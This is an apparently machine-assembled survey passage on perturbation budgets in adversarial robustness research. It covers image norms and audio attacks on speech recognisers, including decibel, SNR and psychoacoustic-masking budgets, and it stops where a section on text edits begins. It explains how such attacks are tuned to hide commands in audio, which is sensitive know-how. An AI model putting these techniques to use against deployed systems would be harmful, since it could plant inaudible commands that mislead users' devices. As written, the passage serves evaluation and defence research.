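# Perturbation budgets beyond images: audio, text and language-model jailbreaks

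## What an image perturbation budget fixes and what it assumes

A perturbation budget is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input in a test of a machine-learning model's robustness. The idea comes from image classification, where a model gives a photograph a label such as "cat" or "truck". The best-known image budget is 8/255, which means that no colour value in the image may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers have since set budgets for speech recordings, text and the prompts of large language models, often using the same form as the image budget. Whether the justification for the image budget also applies to them depends on what 8/255 fixes and what it assumes.

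Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use "adversarial example" broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most of the research uses a narrower definition that also limits the size of the attacker's change. In the version given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, an image x with correct label y becomes an adversarial example when a change δ makes the model f misclassify it, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y, and the size of δ is at most ε, the budget.

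The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the three usual norms for images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. For a given norm and limit, all the inputs within that limit of x form a norm ball, and the attacker may use any of them.

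The ball is only one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters (white-box) to, at most, the ability to send inputs and read the answers (black-box). The budget belongs under capabilities. "Robust at 8/255" is therefore usually shorthand for robust to a white-box attacker who wants any wrong label and may change every colour value by up to 8/255.

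### The arithmetic of 8/255

A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of eight steps is then 8/255, or about 3.1% of the range. With this budget, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0, since the result must still be a valid image.

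Notation for ε varies enough to cause mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) states ε on the 0-to-255 scale, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) divides it by 255. So "ε = 8", "ε = 8/255" and "ε = 0.031" can all refer to the same budget.

The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full amount at once. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. The L2 norm of a change is at most its L-infinity norm times the square root of the number of values, an inequality that *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to convert between budgets. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the L2 norm is therefore at most √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

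An attacker has good reason to use the whole allowance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that the most damaging change to a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 96 times the average absolute weight, although no input has moved by more than 3.1%. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on neural networks, repeats a similar step. It moves each value in the direction that increases the model's error, then reduces any total change larger than ε back to ε.

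The figure of 1.74 also shows that a budget in one norm is a poor guide to a budget in another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Neither ball contains the other. The corners of the L-infinity ball are more than three times as far from the original image, in L2 distance, as the L2 budget allows. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, about 127 steps, while the L-infinity budget allows only 8.

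The L2 distance that an L-infinity budget permits also depends on image size. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the leaderboard halves the L-infinity budget to 4/255, but on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels that still permits an L2 distance of about 6.1. Both settings remain in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) measures robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

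### What the number takes for granted

This arithmetic does not explain why the limit should be eight steps. The original case for an L-infinity limit was about precision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a change smaller than that. That argument covers only changes of less than one step, and an image file does record a change of eight. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the infinity norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Croce and colleagues say that they took their thresholds from the existing literature, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

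Nobody can look at every image in a ball, so the evaluator gives them all the original image's label. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation. It makes automatic scoring possible, but the score will be wrong for any image in the ball that doesn't fit that label.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the assumption at 8/255. Under attack, their best model classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to classify the misclassified images. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the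 human raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attacked image showed a fairly clear object of the wrong class.

The team estimated that people would average about 90% accuracy on the full attacked set, assuming they would correctly label every image the model got right. The study was small, with three raters who all belonged to the research team. Its images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, and such attacks tend to fool people more. Still, the result suggests that the constant-label assumption mostly holds at 8/255 but fails often enough that a model could score 99% only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

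A budget can also be too generous and reward a model for ignoring changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered images so that people labeled them differently but the model's prediction stayed the same. Models with more L0 robustness did worse on these images.

A perturbation can leave an image's correct label unchanged and still be noticeable, but papers often conflate preserving the label with being imperceptible. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural one, acknowledges that this is hard to define rigorously, and uses an L-infinity bound instead.

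In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested which perturbations people notice by showing 330 participants 50 images each, made from ten photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Every photograph appeared once unaltered and once at each of four perturbation sizes (1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority of the images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably catch fewer. The result may not carry over to tiny CIFAR images, but 8/255 is hard to defend as a limit of visibility on photographs of ordinary size.

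Distance is also an unreliable measure of how visible a change is, and raising or lowering ε does not fix this. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* notes that shifting one corner pixel by ε has the same L-infinity norm as shifting the entire picture by ε. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

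A single standard budget makes every attack and defence comparable. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recomputed the rankings of 30 published defences across a range of budgets to test how far the comparison depends on the value chosen. All 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five under L2. The rankings also depended on the norm, and the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity fell into the bottom half under L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L2.

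Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the single number with a curve of accuracy against budget, as Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019. A curve also helps catch faulty tests. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so if a model appears to beat random guessing there, the attack used to test it is broken.

### Attackers with other limits

The standard rules also assume that the attacker starts with an original input, drawn at random from the test data, and must make only a small change to it. Outside images, this assumption causes more trouble than the others. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers are in that position. They sorted attackers into five types by action space, meaning the set of inputs an attacker is free to submit.

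| Action space | Starts from a given input? | What limits the attacker | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | A person must see no difference from the original | A road sign with invisible alterations (often cited, but Gilmer and colleagues find it unconvincing) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | The content must survive, however visible the change | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
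| Non-suspicious input | No | The input must seem ordinary to a person | A television advert gives a covert command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | No | The input must carry a certain kind of payload | A spammer gets an advertisement past an email filter |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The streaming case comes closest to the standard rules but doesn't match them. The pirate has an original, because the audience wants this particular fight. But viewers also want the pirate to succeed, and will put up with cropping, a thick border, or a camera pointed at a television screen. All of these can change pixel values by far more than 8/255. A copyright filter that withstands every change within 8/255 may still fail against the crops that pirates already use.

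Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would need to attack with indistinguishable perturbations and found no compelling example. They knew of no case where an attacker strictly needed stealth, though it often helps. On the road-sign example, they reply that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

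They add that an attacker may not need to perturb anything. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to misclassify one. Defences tuned to a norm ball often make this attack easier, because they tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The record model of Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classifies 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images and so gets roughly one in sixteen wrong, while the best undefended models are close to 100% accurate.

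Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took the strongest defence then available, built for an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and changed only background pixels, leaving the digit readable. The defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. The defence's robustness within its budget gave very little protection against an attacker who only had to keep the digit legible.

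### The case for a bounded toy problem

Carlini and colleagues grant much of this. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and cite the critique, which Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, as he did their paper. They defend stating a budget on the grounds that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, the claim "this model is robust" is either so vague that no experiment can contradict it or so broad that swapping the picture for a different one refutes it. A stated budget makes the claim testable without making it trivially false.

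A perturbation budget constrains both attacker and defender. If a defender claims robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5, an attack that succeeds only outside that ball may be useful research, but it does not break the claim. An attack that succeeds inside the ball does, and the defender cannot then switch to a different definition. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, and they rightly read the count as a warning about how hard robustness is to measure. The count is also evidence that stating a budget is useful, since nobody could have overturned those results if the defenders had not specified what they were claiming.

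The other part of the reply is that a model must survive small perturbations to survive realistic attacks. Carlini and colleagues write that a model which fails inside the ball will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models. They do not prove this, and it holds only if the realistic attacker can submit at least everything in the ball. The streaming pirate meets this condition, because anyone free to crop a video can also add faint noise to it. Someone who stands in front of a camera and cannot set individual pixel values does not meet it, and neither does an attacker who gets five attempts and cannot see the model's parameters. For attackers like these, a failure at 8/255 is little more than a reason for suspicion.

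The toy problem has turned out to be hard. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who wrote the 2014 paper, meant it as an easily evaluated exercise whose solution might generalise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still list it as largely unsolved, although they say the ball made quantitative comparison possible. On balance, the reply succeeds as a defence of the benchmark. It gives less support to claims that a deployed system is secure, which need a separate argument about what the system's actual attackers can submit.

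Carlini and colleagues ask authors to justify any norm bound they place on an attacker. In a new medium, justifying the bound requires answering three questions.

- **Distance from what?** There must be an original that the attacker has some reason to stay close to. A speech recording can supply one. Most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, have none that matters.
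- **In what unit?** Pixel steps suit images because image files store brightness on a fixed scale. Audio budgets often use decibels, and text has no small step between one word and the next.
- **Standing in for what?** The limit may represent a change that nobody notices, a meaning that survives, or the effort an attacker can afford. Listeners can check the first and readers the second, but neither can say whether a limit on effort is realistic.

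## Setting a loudness budget for audio

An attack on a speech recording often depends on people nearby hearing nothing odd, so the attacker tries to stay close to the original. Choosing a unit to measure that closeness is harder. A digital recording stores sound as a list of numbers called samples, typically 16,000 per second in speech research. In 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. A change of 100 steps would be inaudible under a shout but could be easy to hear under a whisper. Most audio budgets therefore measure the perturbation relative to the original clip.

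### The image convention applied to speech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set a pattern that several later papers followed. They kept the L-infinity norm that most image researchers used, applied it to samples instead of pixels, and expressed the result in decibels, a logarithmic scale:

dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀ |xᵢ|

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The first quantity is the peak level of a clip. (The published formula omits the absolute value, which is needed because negative samples have no logarithm.) The second is the relative loudness of the perturbation, which is its peak level minus that of the original clip. It is negative when the perturbation peaks lower than the speech, and more negative means quieter. Each 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so a perturbation at −20 dB peaks at 10% of the clip's peak and one at −40 dB at 1%.

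Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. Their attack was white-box, and they fed the altered file to the network directly, without a loudspeaker or microphone. They counted a success only when the output exactly matched a chosen phrase. They saw little point in untargeted attacks on speech, since an attacker gains nothing from turning "test sentence" into "test sentense".

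Minimising the peak of δ directly tends to make the optimisation oscillate without settling. The attack therefore minimises energy and treats the peak as a ceiling:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

Here t is the target phrase, ℓ measures how far the network is from transcribing it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack starts with a high loudness limit τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from that perturbation, until it can no longer find one that works.

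This procedure uses τ as a search tool rather than a limit fixed in advance, so the decibel figures in the paper are results of the attack. Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and gave each clip ten incorrect target phrases chosen at random. The attack succeeded on every pair of clip and phrase, and the perturbations had a mean relative loudness of −31 dB. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from about 18% of the clip's peak down to 0.6%.

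The 100% success rate applies to an attacker who can make each perturbation as loud as the clip requires. The −31 dB figure is the mean across those perturbations. If an evaluator had imposed it as a hard limit, about half of them would have exceeded it, assuming the mean lies near the middle of the spread. Summarising the result as "100% success at −31 dB" would therefore be a mistake.

The loudness needed also changed a great deal with the task:

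| Task | Mean dB_x(δ) | Share of the clip's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with an improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

With the improved loss, the attack stops raising a letter's probability once that letter is the most probable one. If the target is "ABCD" and the network currently outputs "ABCX", the standard loss keeps making the A more probable, although only the last letter needs to change. The improved loss makes the perturbation 7 dB quieter, but the result reliably fools only a simple decoder that picks the most probable character at each moment. A decoder that weighs several candidate transcriptions often produces something close to the target but not identical.

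DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, because it divides audio into 50 frames per second and assigns no more than one character to each. Attacks on music needed more noise than attacks on speech, and more computation, with 20,000 optimisation steps compared with at most 5,000 for speech. Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was the easiest task. This may explain why long clips were easier to attack than short ones, because the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target.

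The loudness budget also depends on what happens to the file after the attack. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive added random noise and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. Starting from −31 dB, that means roughly −21 dB and −16 dB. None of these perturbations worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The comparison is loose because those sound levels are averages over time, whereas dB_x(δ) compares the highest sample in the perturbation with the highest in the clip. Their abstract also describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. A level of −31 dB would fit that description as a ratio of powers (0.08%) but not as a ratio of amplitudes (2.8%).

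### Converting between amplitude, relative peak and energy

Papers on speech recognition use three units, and a number in one of them can look very different in another.

The simplest is an amplitude bound, which limits the change to any sample in steps of the 16-bit scale. It suits an attacker who must fix the perturbation before seeing the clip. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, searched for a single nine-second sound that would garble almost any speech. They trained it on 5,000 Common Voice clips. An attack counted as a success when turning the original transcription into the new one took character edits amounting to more than half the original's length. Their results on unseen clips were:

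| Amplitude bound (steps) | Mean dB_x(δ) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% |

The paper's headline result, 89% success at about −32 dB, comes from the bound of 300. If the perturbation uses its full allowance, every row implies a typical clip peak of about 12,400 steps. But clips vary in loudness and the perturbation does not adjust to them, so the same 300 steps are −20 dB relative to a clip that peaks at 3,000 and −40 dB relative to one that peaks at 30,000. In some clips, the noise is therefore much louder relative to the audio than the −32 dB average suggests.

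An amplitude bound also needs a stated scale, because without one a reader cannot tell how large the bound is. In *WaveGuard*, a study of how to detect attacked audio, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) used a bound of 400 and specified that samples ran from −32,768 to 32,768. Much audio software rescales samples to run from −1 to 1, where the same bound is about 0.012.

The reference level matters just as much once a paper converts steps to decibels. Measured against full scale, the largest value the file can hold, a bound of 100 is

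20 · log₁₀(100 / 32,768) = −50.3 dB.

In a clip that peaks at 3,000, the same bound gives

20 · log₁₀(100 / 3,000) = −29.5 dB.

Two papers could report these figures for the same perturbation, and one would seem to have used noise eleven times quieter.

By the same conversion, a perturbation that peaks at 8/255 of the clip's peak, matching the image budget, has a relative loudness of 20 · log₁₀(8/255) = −30.1 dB. This is almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB, but the match does not justify either number. The image budget is a fraction of the full range an image can hold, while dB_x(δ) is measured relative to the peak of one particular clip, and −31 dB is only where an optimiser stopped. The match also does not suggest that −30 dB is inaudible, since an 8/255 change to an image is often visible.

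The third unit, the signal-to-noise ratio or SNR, compares energy over the whole clip:

SNR(x, δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Its direction is the opposite of dB_x(δ), so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. An evaluator who wants an SNR of at least s can turn it into an ordinary L2 budget. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, give the radius as

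ε = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20)

The ball is larger for a louder or longer clip, because loudness and length both increase ‖x‖₂. Dividing by the square root of the number of samples removes the effect of length. The root-mean-square (RMS) level of the perturbation may then be at most 10^(−s/20) times that of the speech, which is 10% at 20 dB and 1% at 40 dB. For a three-second clip with 48,000 samples and an RMS level of 1,000 steps, ‖x‖₂ is about 219,000, so a 20 dB target allows an L2 distance of about 21,900, or an RMS perturbation of 100 steps.

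Peak-based and energy-based figures can disagree sharply. Take a clip with a peak of 10,000 and an RMS level of 1,000, and suppose that the attacker moves every sample up or down by exactly 300. By peak, the perturbation scores

20 · log₁₀(300 / 10,000) = −30.5 dB,

which looks much like Carlini and Wagner's average. Its SNR is only

20 · log₁₀(1,000 / 300) = 10.5 dB,

which means that the noise carries 9% as much energy as the speech.

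The 20 dB between these figures is the clip's crest factor, the ratio of its peak to its RMS level in decibels. Writing C for the crest factor, the general conversion is

SNR = −dB_x(δ) − C(x) + C(δ)

In the example, C(x) is 20 dB and C(δ) is zero, because every sample of the perturbation has the same magnitude. Speech has short peaks and many pauses, so its crest factor tends to be high. L-infinity attacks tend to spread their noise evenly, which keeps C(δ) low. Both tendencies make the perturbation seem quieter in a peak-based figure than in an SNR.

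The gap can also go the other way. If the attacker changes only one sample by 300 steps in a three-second clip of the same level, the peak figure is still −30.5 dB, but the SNR rises to about 57 dB. An energy limit is lenient on short clicks, and a peak limit is lenient on continuous hiss. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing the shapes of both the clip and the perturbation.

### Letting the recording hide the perturbation

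Whether a listener hears noise depends partly on its timing and pitch, which peak level and SNR do not measure. A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression saves space by using models of hearing to discard masked sounds. An attacker can use the same models to choose the times and frequencies at which to add noise.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this against Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They argue that SNR does not represent the noise that people perceive. Their method splits the original clip into short time windows and computes a hearing threshold H(t, k) for every window t and frequency k. The rule for the perturbation is

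D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) for all t and k,

where D(t, k) is the size of the change at that time and frequency, in decibels relative to the loudest component of the original. The budget is then a table of limits that differs from clip to clip. Where the speech is loud, the table permits noise that a uniform limit would forbid. In a pause, it may permit almost none.

The thresholds proved hard to meet, so Schönherr and colleagues added an allowance λ, the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed them. They measured success by word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the transcription into the attacker's target, divided by the number of words in the target. A low rate therefore means a successful attack. After 1,000 optimisation steps on speech, the rate was 1.8% with no thresholds, 7.5% with λ at 30 dB, 77% at 10 dB and 129%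 at 0 dB. (The rate can pass 100% when the recogniser outputs extra words.) Some attacks still succeeded at 0 dB, but the average transcription was far from the target.

Schönherr and colleagues considered an allowance of λ = 20 dB a good trade-off, which lets a component reach ten times the amplitude of the hearing model's threshold. They describe the thresholds as tight, so exceeding them may not produce obvious noise, but the budget is then no longer "below the threshold of hearing". Even with λ = 0, some of the perturbation exceeded the thresholds, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. Comparing masking-based attacks therefore requires knowing both λ and the hearing model.

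Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, after finding that listeners could often hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. They compute the threshold in three steps:

1. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the quietest level people can hear and are the strongest sound in their neighbourhood.
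2. Work out how much each masker hides at surrounding frequencies. The effect falls off quickly below the masker's frequency and more slowly above it, especially for loud maskers.
3. Add these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence, which gives one combined threshold θ_x(k) for each frequency k.

Under their formulas, a single masker at 1,000 Hz with a level of 80 dB hides sound of up to about 72 dB at the same frequency. On the Bark scale of pitch, where one step is about 160 Hz at this point, the masker hides up to about 59 dB one step higher but only about 45 dB one step lower. A component of the perturbation can therefore come within about 8 dB of the masker, which a uniform limit of −31 dB would have ruled out.

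Qin and colleagues enforce the threshold with a hinge penalty, which is zero for any component under the threshold and grows with the excess for any component above it:

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = 1/(⌊N/2⌋ + 1) · Σₖ max{p̄_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0}

Here p̄_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and N is the number of samples in a window. With N = 2,048, the sum covers 1,025 frequencies. The full objective is ℓ_net + α · ℓ_θ, where ℓ_net measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target phrase and α weights the penalty ℓ_θ.

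Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also making it fool the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation, much as Carlini and Wagner did. It starts with an amplitude bound of 2,000 steps and checks for success every ten iterations. After each success, it takes the smaller of the current bound and the perturbation's peak, then multiplies that by 0.8 (a cut of 1.9 dB) to set the new bound.

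The second stage removes the amplitude bound and adds the masking penalty, weighted by α, which starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, α rises by a fifth if the attack currently works, and every 50 iterations it falls by a fifth if the attack fails. A higher α puts more weight on making the perturbation inaudible. The first stage runs for 1,000 iterations and the second for 4,000. The method reached the exact target on all 1,000 clips tested from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

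The second stage does not bound amplitude, so dB_x(δ) may rise while the perturbation becomes harder to hear. A peak figure then describes the result poorly, and a defence tuned to a peak budget may never have been exposed to such a perturbation.

The penalty is also weaker than a budget, because it is an average and the optimiser may leave it above zero. In the formula above, one component that exceeds the threshold by 41 dB adds the same penalty as all 1,025 components exceeding it by 0.04 dB, although only the first is likely to be audible. For numerical stability, the implementation compares powers instead of decibels, which penalises large excesses much more heavily. To turn the method into a budget, an evaluator would have to set a maximum excess and reject any perturbation that went over it.

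Masking budgets also assume a playback volume, because the threshold of hearing in silence is an absolute sound level and an audio file doesn't specify how loudly it will be played. Qin and colleagues relate the file to sound levels by assigning 96 dB to the loudest component of the spectrum, and Schönherr and colleagues cap it at 95 dB. Someone who turns the volume above the assumed level will hear components that were just below the threshold.

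Here too, perturbations had to be louder to work in a room. The masked perturbations never worked after a simulator added room echoes. Qin and colleagues made a more robust version by finding the smallest amplitude bound that worked in one random simulated room, then raising it by 300 steps. That version succeeded 63% of the time in simulated rooms that were not used to create it. Adding the masking penalty reduced success to about 50%, and the result was easier to hear than the original masked attack.

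### How far current budgets differ

Recent studies of speech recognition mostly state their budgets as SNR limits, but the limits vary widely. The last column of this table applies each limit to speech with an RMS level of 1,000 steps.

| Study | SNR limit | Measured over | Largest RMS perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness* | 35, 40 and 45 dB | Whole clip | 18, 10 and 6 steps |
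| Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues | 0 to 40 dB | Whole clip | 1,000 to 10 steps |
| Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken* | 20 dB | The three seconds under attack | 100 steps |
| Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker* | 27 dB | Whole clip, as a cap on every sample | 45 steps |

Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. At 40 dB SNR, their untargeted attack raised the largest model's word error rate on LibriSpeech from 1.6% to 34.1%. Random noise raised it to a similar level (32.6%) only at 0 dB, where the noise had as much energy as the speech and 10,000 times as much as the attack. A model's tolerance of ordinary noise at a given SNR therefore doesn't show whether it can withstand an attack at that SNR.

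The paper's budget is also unclear. Its description of the experiment gives targets of 30 and 40 dB, but its results are for 35 and 40 dB, and a difference of 5 dB is a factor of 1.8 in amplitude. The paper also says that a targeted attack counts as successful only above 30 dB, yet it reports average SNRs of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for successful attacks on two of the models.

Olivier and Raj also tested amplitude bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015, on a scale where full volume is 1, and reported average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB, respectively. A perturbation that used the full 0.005 bound could reach 38 dB only in a clip with an RMS level of about 0.4, which is far louder than most recorded speech. Either the attack left much of the bound unused or the averages are wrong. An amplitude bound guarantees only a minimum SNR, so a paper that enforces an amplitude bound but reports SNR should measure the SNR of the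 finished perturbations.

Xie and colleagues allowed much louder noise for an attacker with a harder task. Their attacker hears the opening seconds of an utterance and must prepare noise for the next three seconds in advance, using a language model to predict the words. In its best setting, the attack at an SNR of 20 dB raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, another speech recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6%. White noise at the same SNR had almost no effect.

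They measured the 20 dB SNR over the attacked window alone. If that window is a quarter of a 12-second clip with a steady speech level, measuring the same noise over the whole clip gives an SNR of 26 dB, because the clip contains four times as much speech energy as the window.

A live attacker also cannot know the energy of speech before it is spoken. Xie and colleagues used the true energy in their tests so that the budget would hold exactly. They found that estimating it from the opening seconds would shift the SNR by a median of 1.3 dB, and by up to 3.4 dB in 90% of cases. These shifts are small relative to a 20 dB limit, but they would matter when comparing methods a decibel or two apart.

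Their justification for the number is weaker. In an appendix, they say that the 20 dB constraint follows the distortion measure of Carlini and Wagner. But that measure compares peaks rather than energies, so it is not an SNR. Carlini and Wagner also never proposed a limit of 20 dB. The nearest number in their paper is the mean distortion of −20 dB for attacks that started from music, and converting it to an SNR would require crest factors that are not in the paper.

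Nafez and colleagues chose 27 dB to test a defence for companies that adapt a public speech recogniser and keep the result private. Noise designed against the public model raised the average word error rate of ordinary adapted models from 16.4% to 92.6%, and their defence reduced it to 27.8%. They present 27 dB as a minimum SNR but enforce it as an L-infinity limit, so no sample may change by more than the clip's RMS level divided by 10^(27/20), about 4.5% of that level.

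This limit guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB, but many perturbations with that SNR fall outside it. For speech with an RMS level of 1,000, it lets each sample change by at most 45 steps. An L2 ball of the same SNR would let an attacker change a single sample of a three-second clip by nearly 9,800 steps. The defence's results apply only to the smaller set, so another paper that tests "at 27 dB" with an L2 attack sets a harder test.

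A target SNR can also set a maximum noise level in one part of an experiment and an exact level in another. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues scaled background chatter to match each target SNR exactly, but they only reduced their Gaussian noise, never amplified it. That noise began with an RMS level of 0.01 on a scale where full volume is 1. In a clip with an RMS level of 0.05, it gives an SNR of 14 dB, so targets of 0 and 10 dB would leave it unchanged, while the chatter would still be scaled to match them.

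Differences between attacks can matter more than differences in budget. When Xie and colleagues gave a standard gradient attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 the complete recording, it reached a word error rate of at most 17% at 20 dB. Olivier and Raj reached 45% on the largest Whisper model at 35 dB, with about a thirtieth of the relative noise energy. Besides targeting different recognisers, the first attack used 40 optimisation steps and three seconds of noise, while the second used 200 steps and noise covering the whole clip. The 20 dB result therefore does not show that Wav2Vec 2.0 is more robust than Whisper.

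### What to report with the number

A reader can compare two audio budgets only if both papers give enough detail to convert them. That takes more than a number followed by "dB":

- The formula, the reference level and the scale of the samples. "−30 dB" could mean below the clip's peak or below full scale.
- The peak and RMS levels of the original clips and of the perturbations. With these four values, anyone can move between amplitude, dB_x(δ) and SNR.
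- The stretch of audio used for the calculation, and how much of the clip the attacker could change.
- The limit that the attack actually enforced, if it differs from the one in the headline.
- Whether the figure is a limit set beforehand or an average of what the attack needed. An average should come with its spread, or better, with the share of attacks that succeed under each of several limits.
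- For a masking budget, the hearing model, the assumed playback level, the allowance λ and the largest excess left in the finished audio.

As with images, results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one, and Nafez and colleagues tested budgets from 17 to 37 dB. The worked example above can be compared with almost any other result if three figures are reported: a maximum change of 300 steps per sample on the 16-bit scale, −30.5 dB relative to the clip's peak, and 10.5 dB SNR over the whole clip.

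## Setting an edit or synonym budget for text

An attacker can make the noise in a recording slightly quieter or louder, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character, as when "film" becomes "films", and a synonym swap replaces the whole word, as when "film" becomes "movie". Numbering the words in a dictionary and subtracting the numbers would not give a meaningful distance between them, because the order is arbitrary. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, add that the usual norms assume inputs of a fixed length, but texts vary in length.

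A small change can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" to "The ferry is now running" changes the word count by only one. The table compares that change with three others.

| Altered sentence | Character edits | Words changed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ferry is not running" | 1 | 1 | Reversed |
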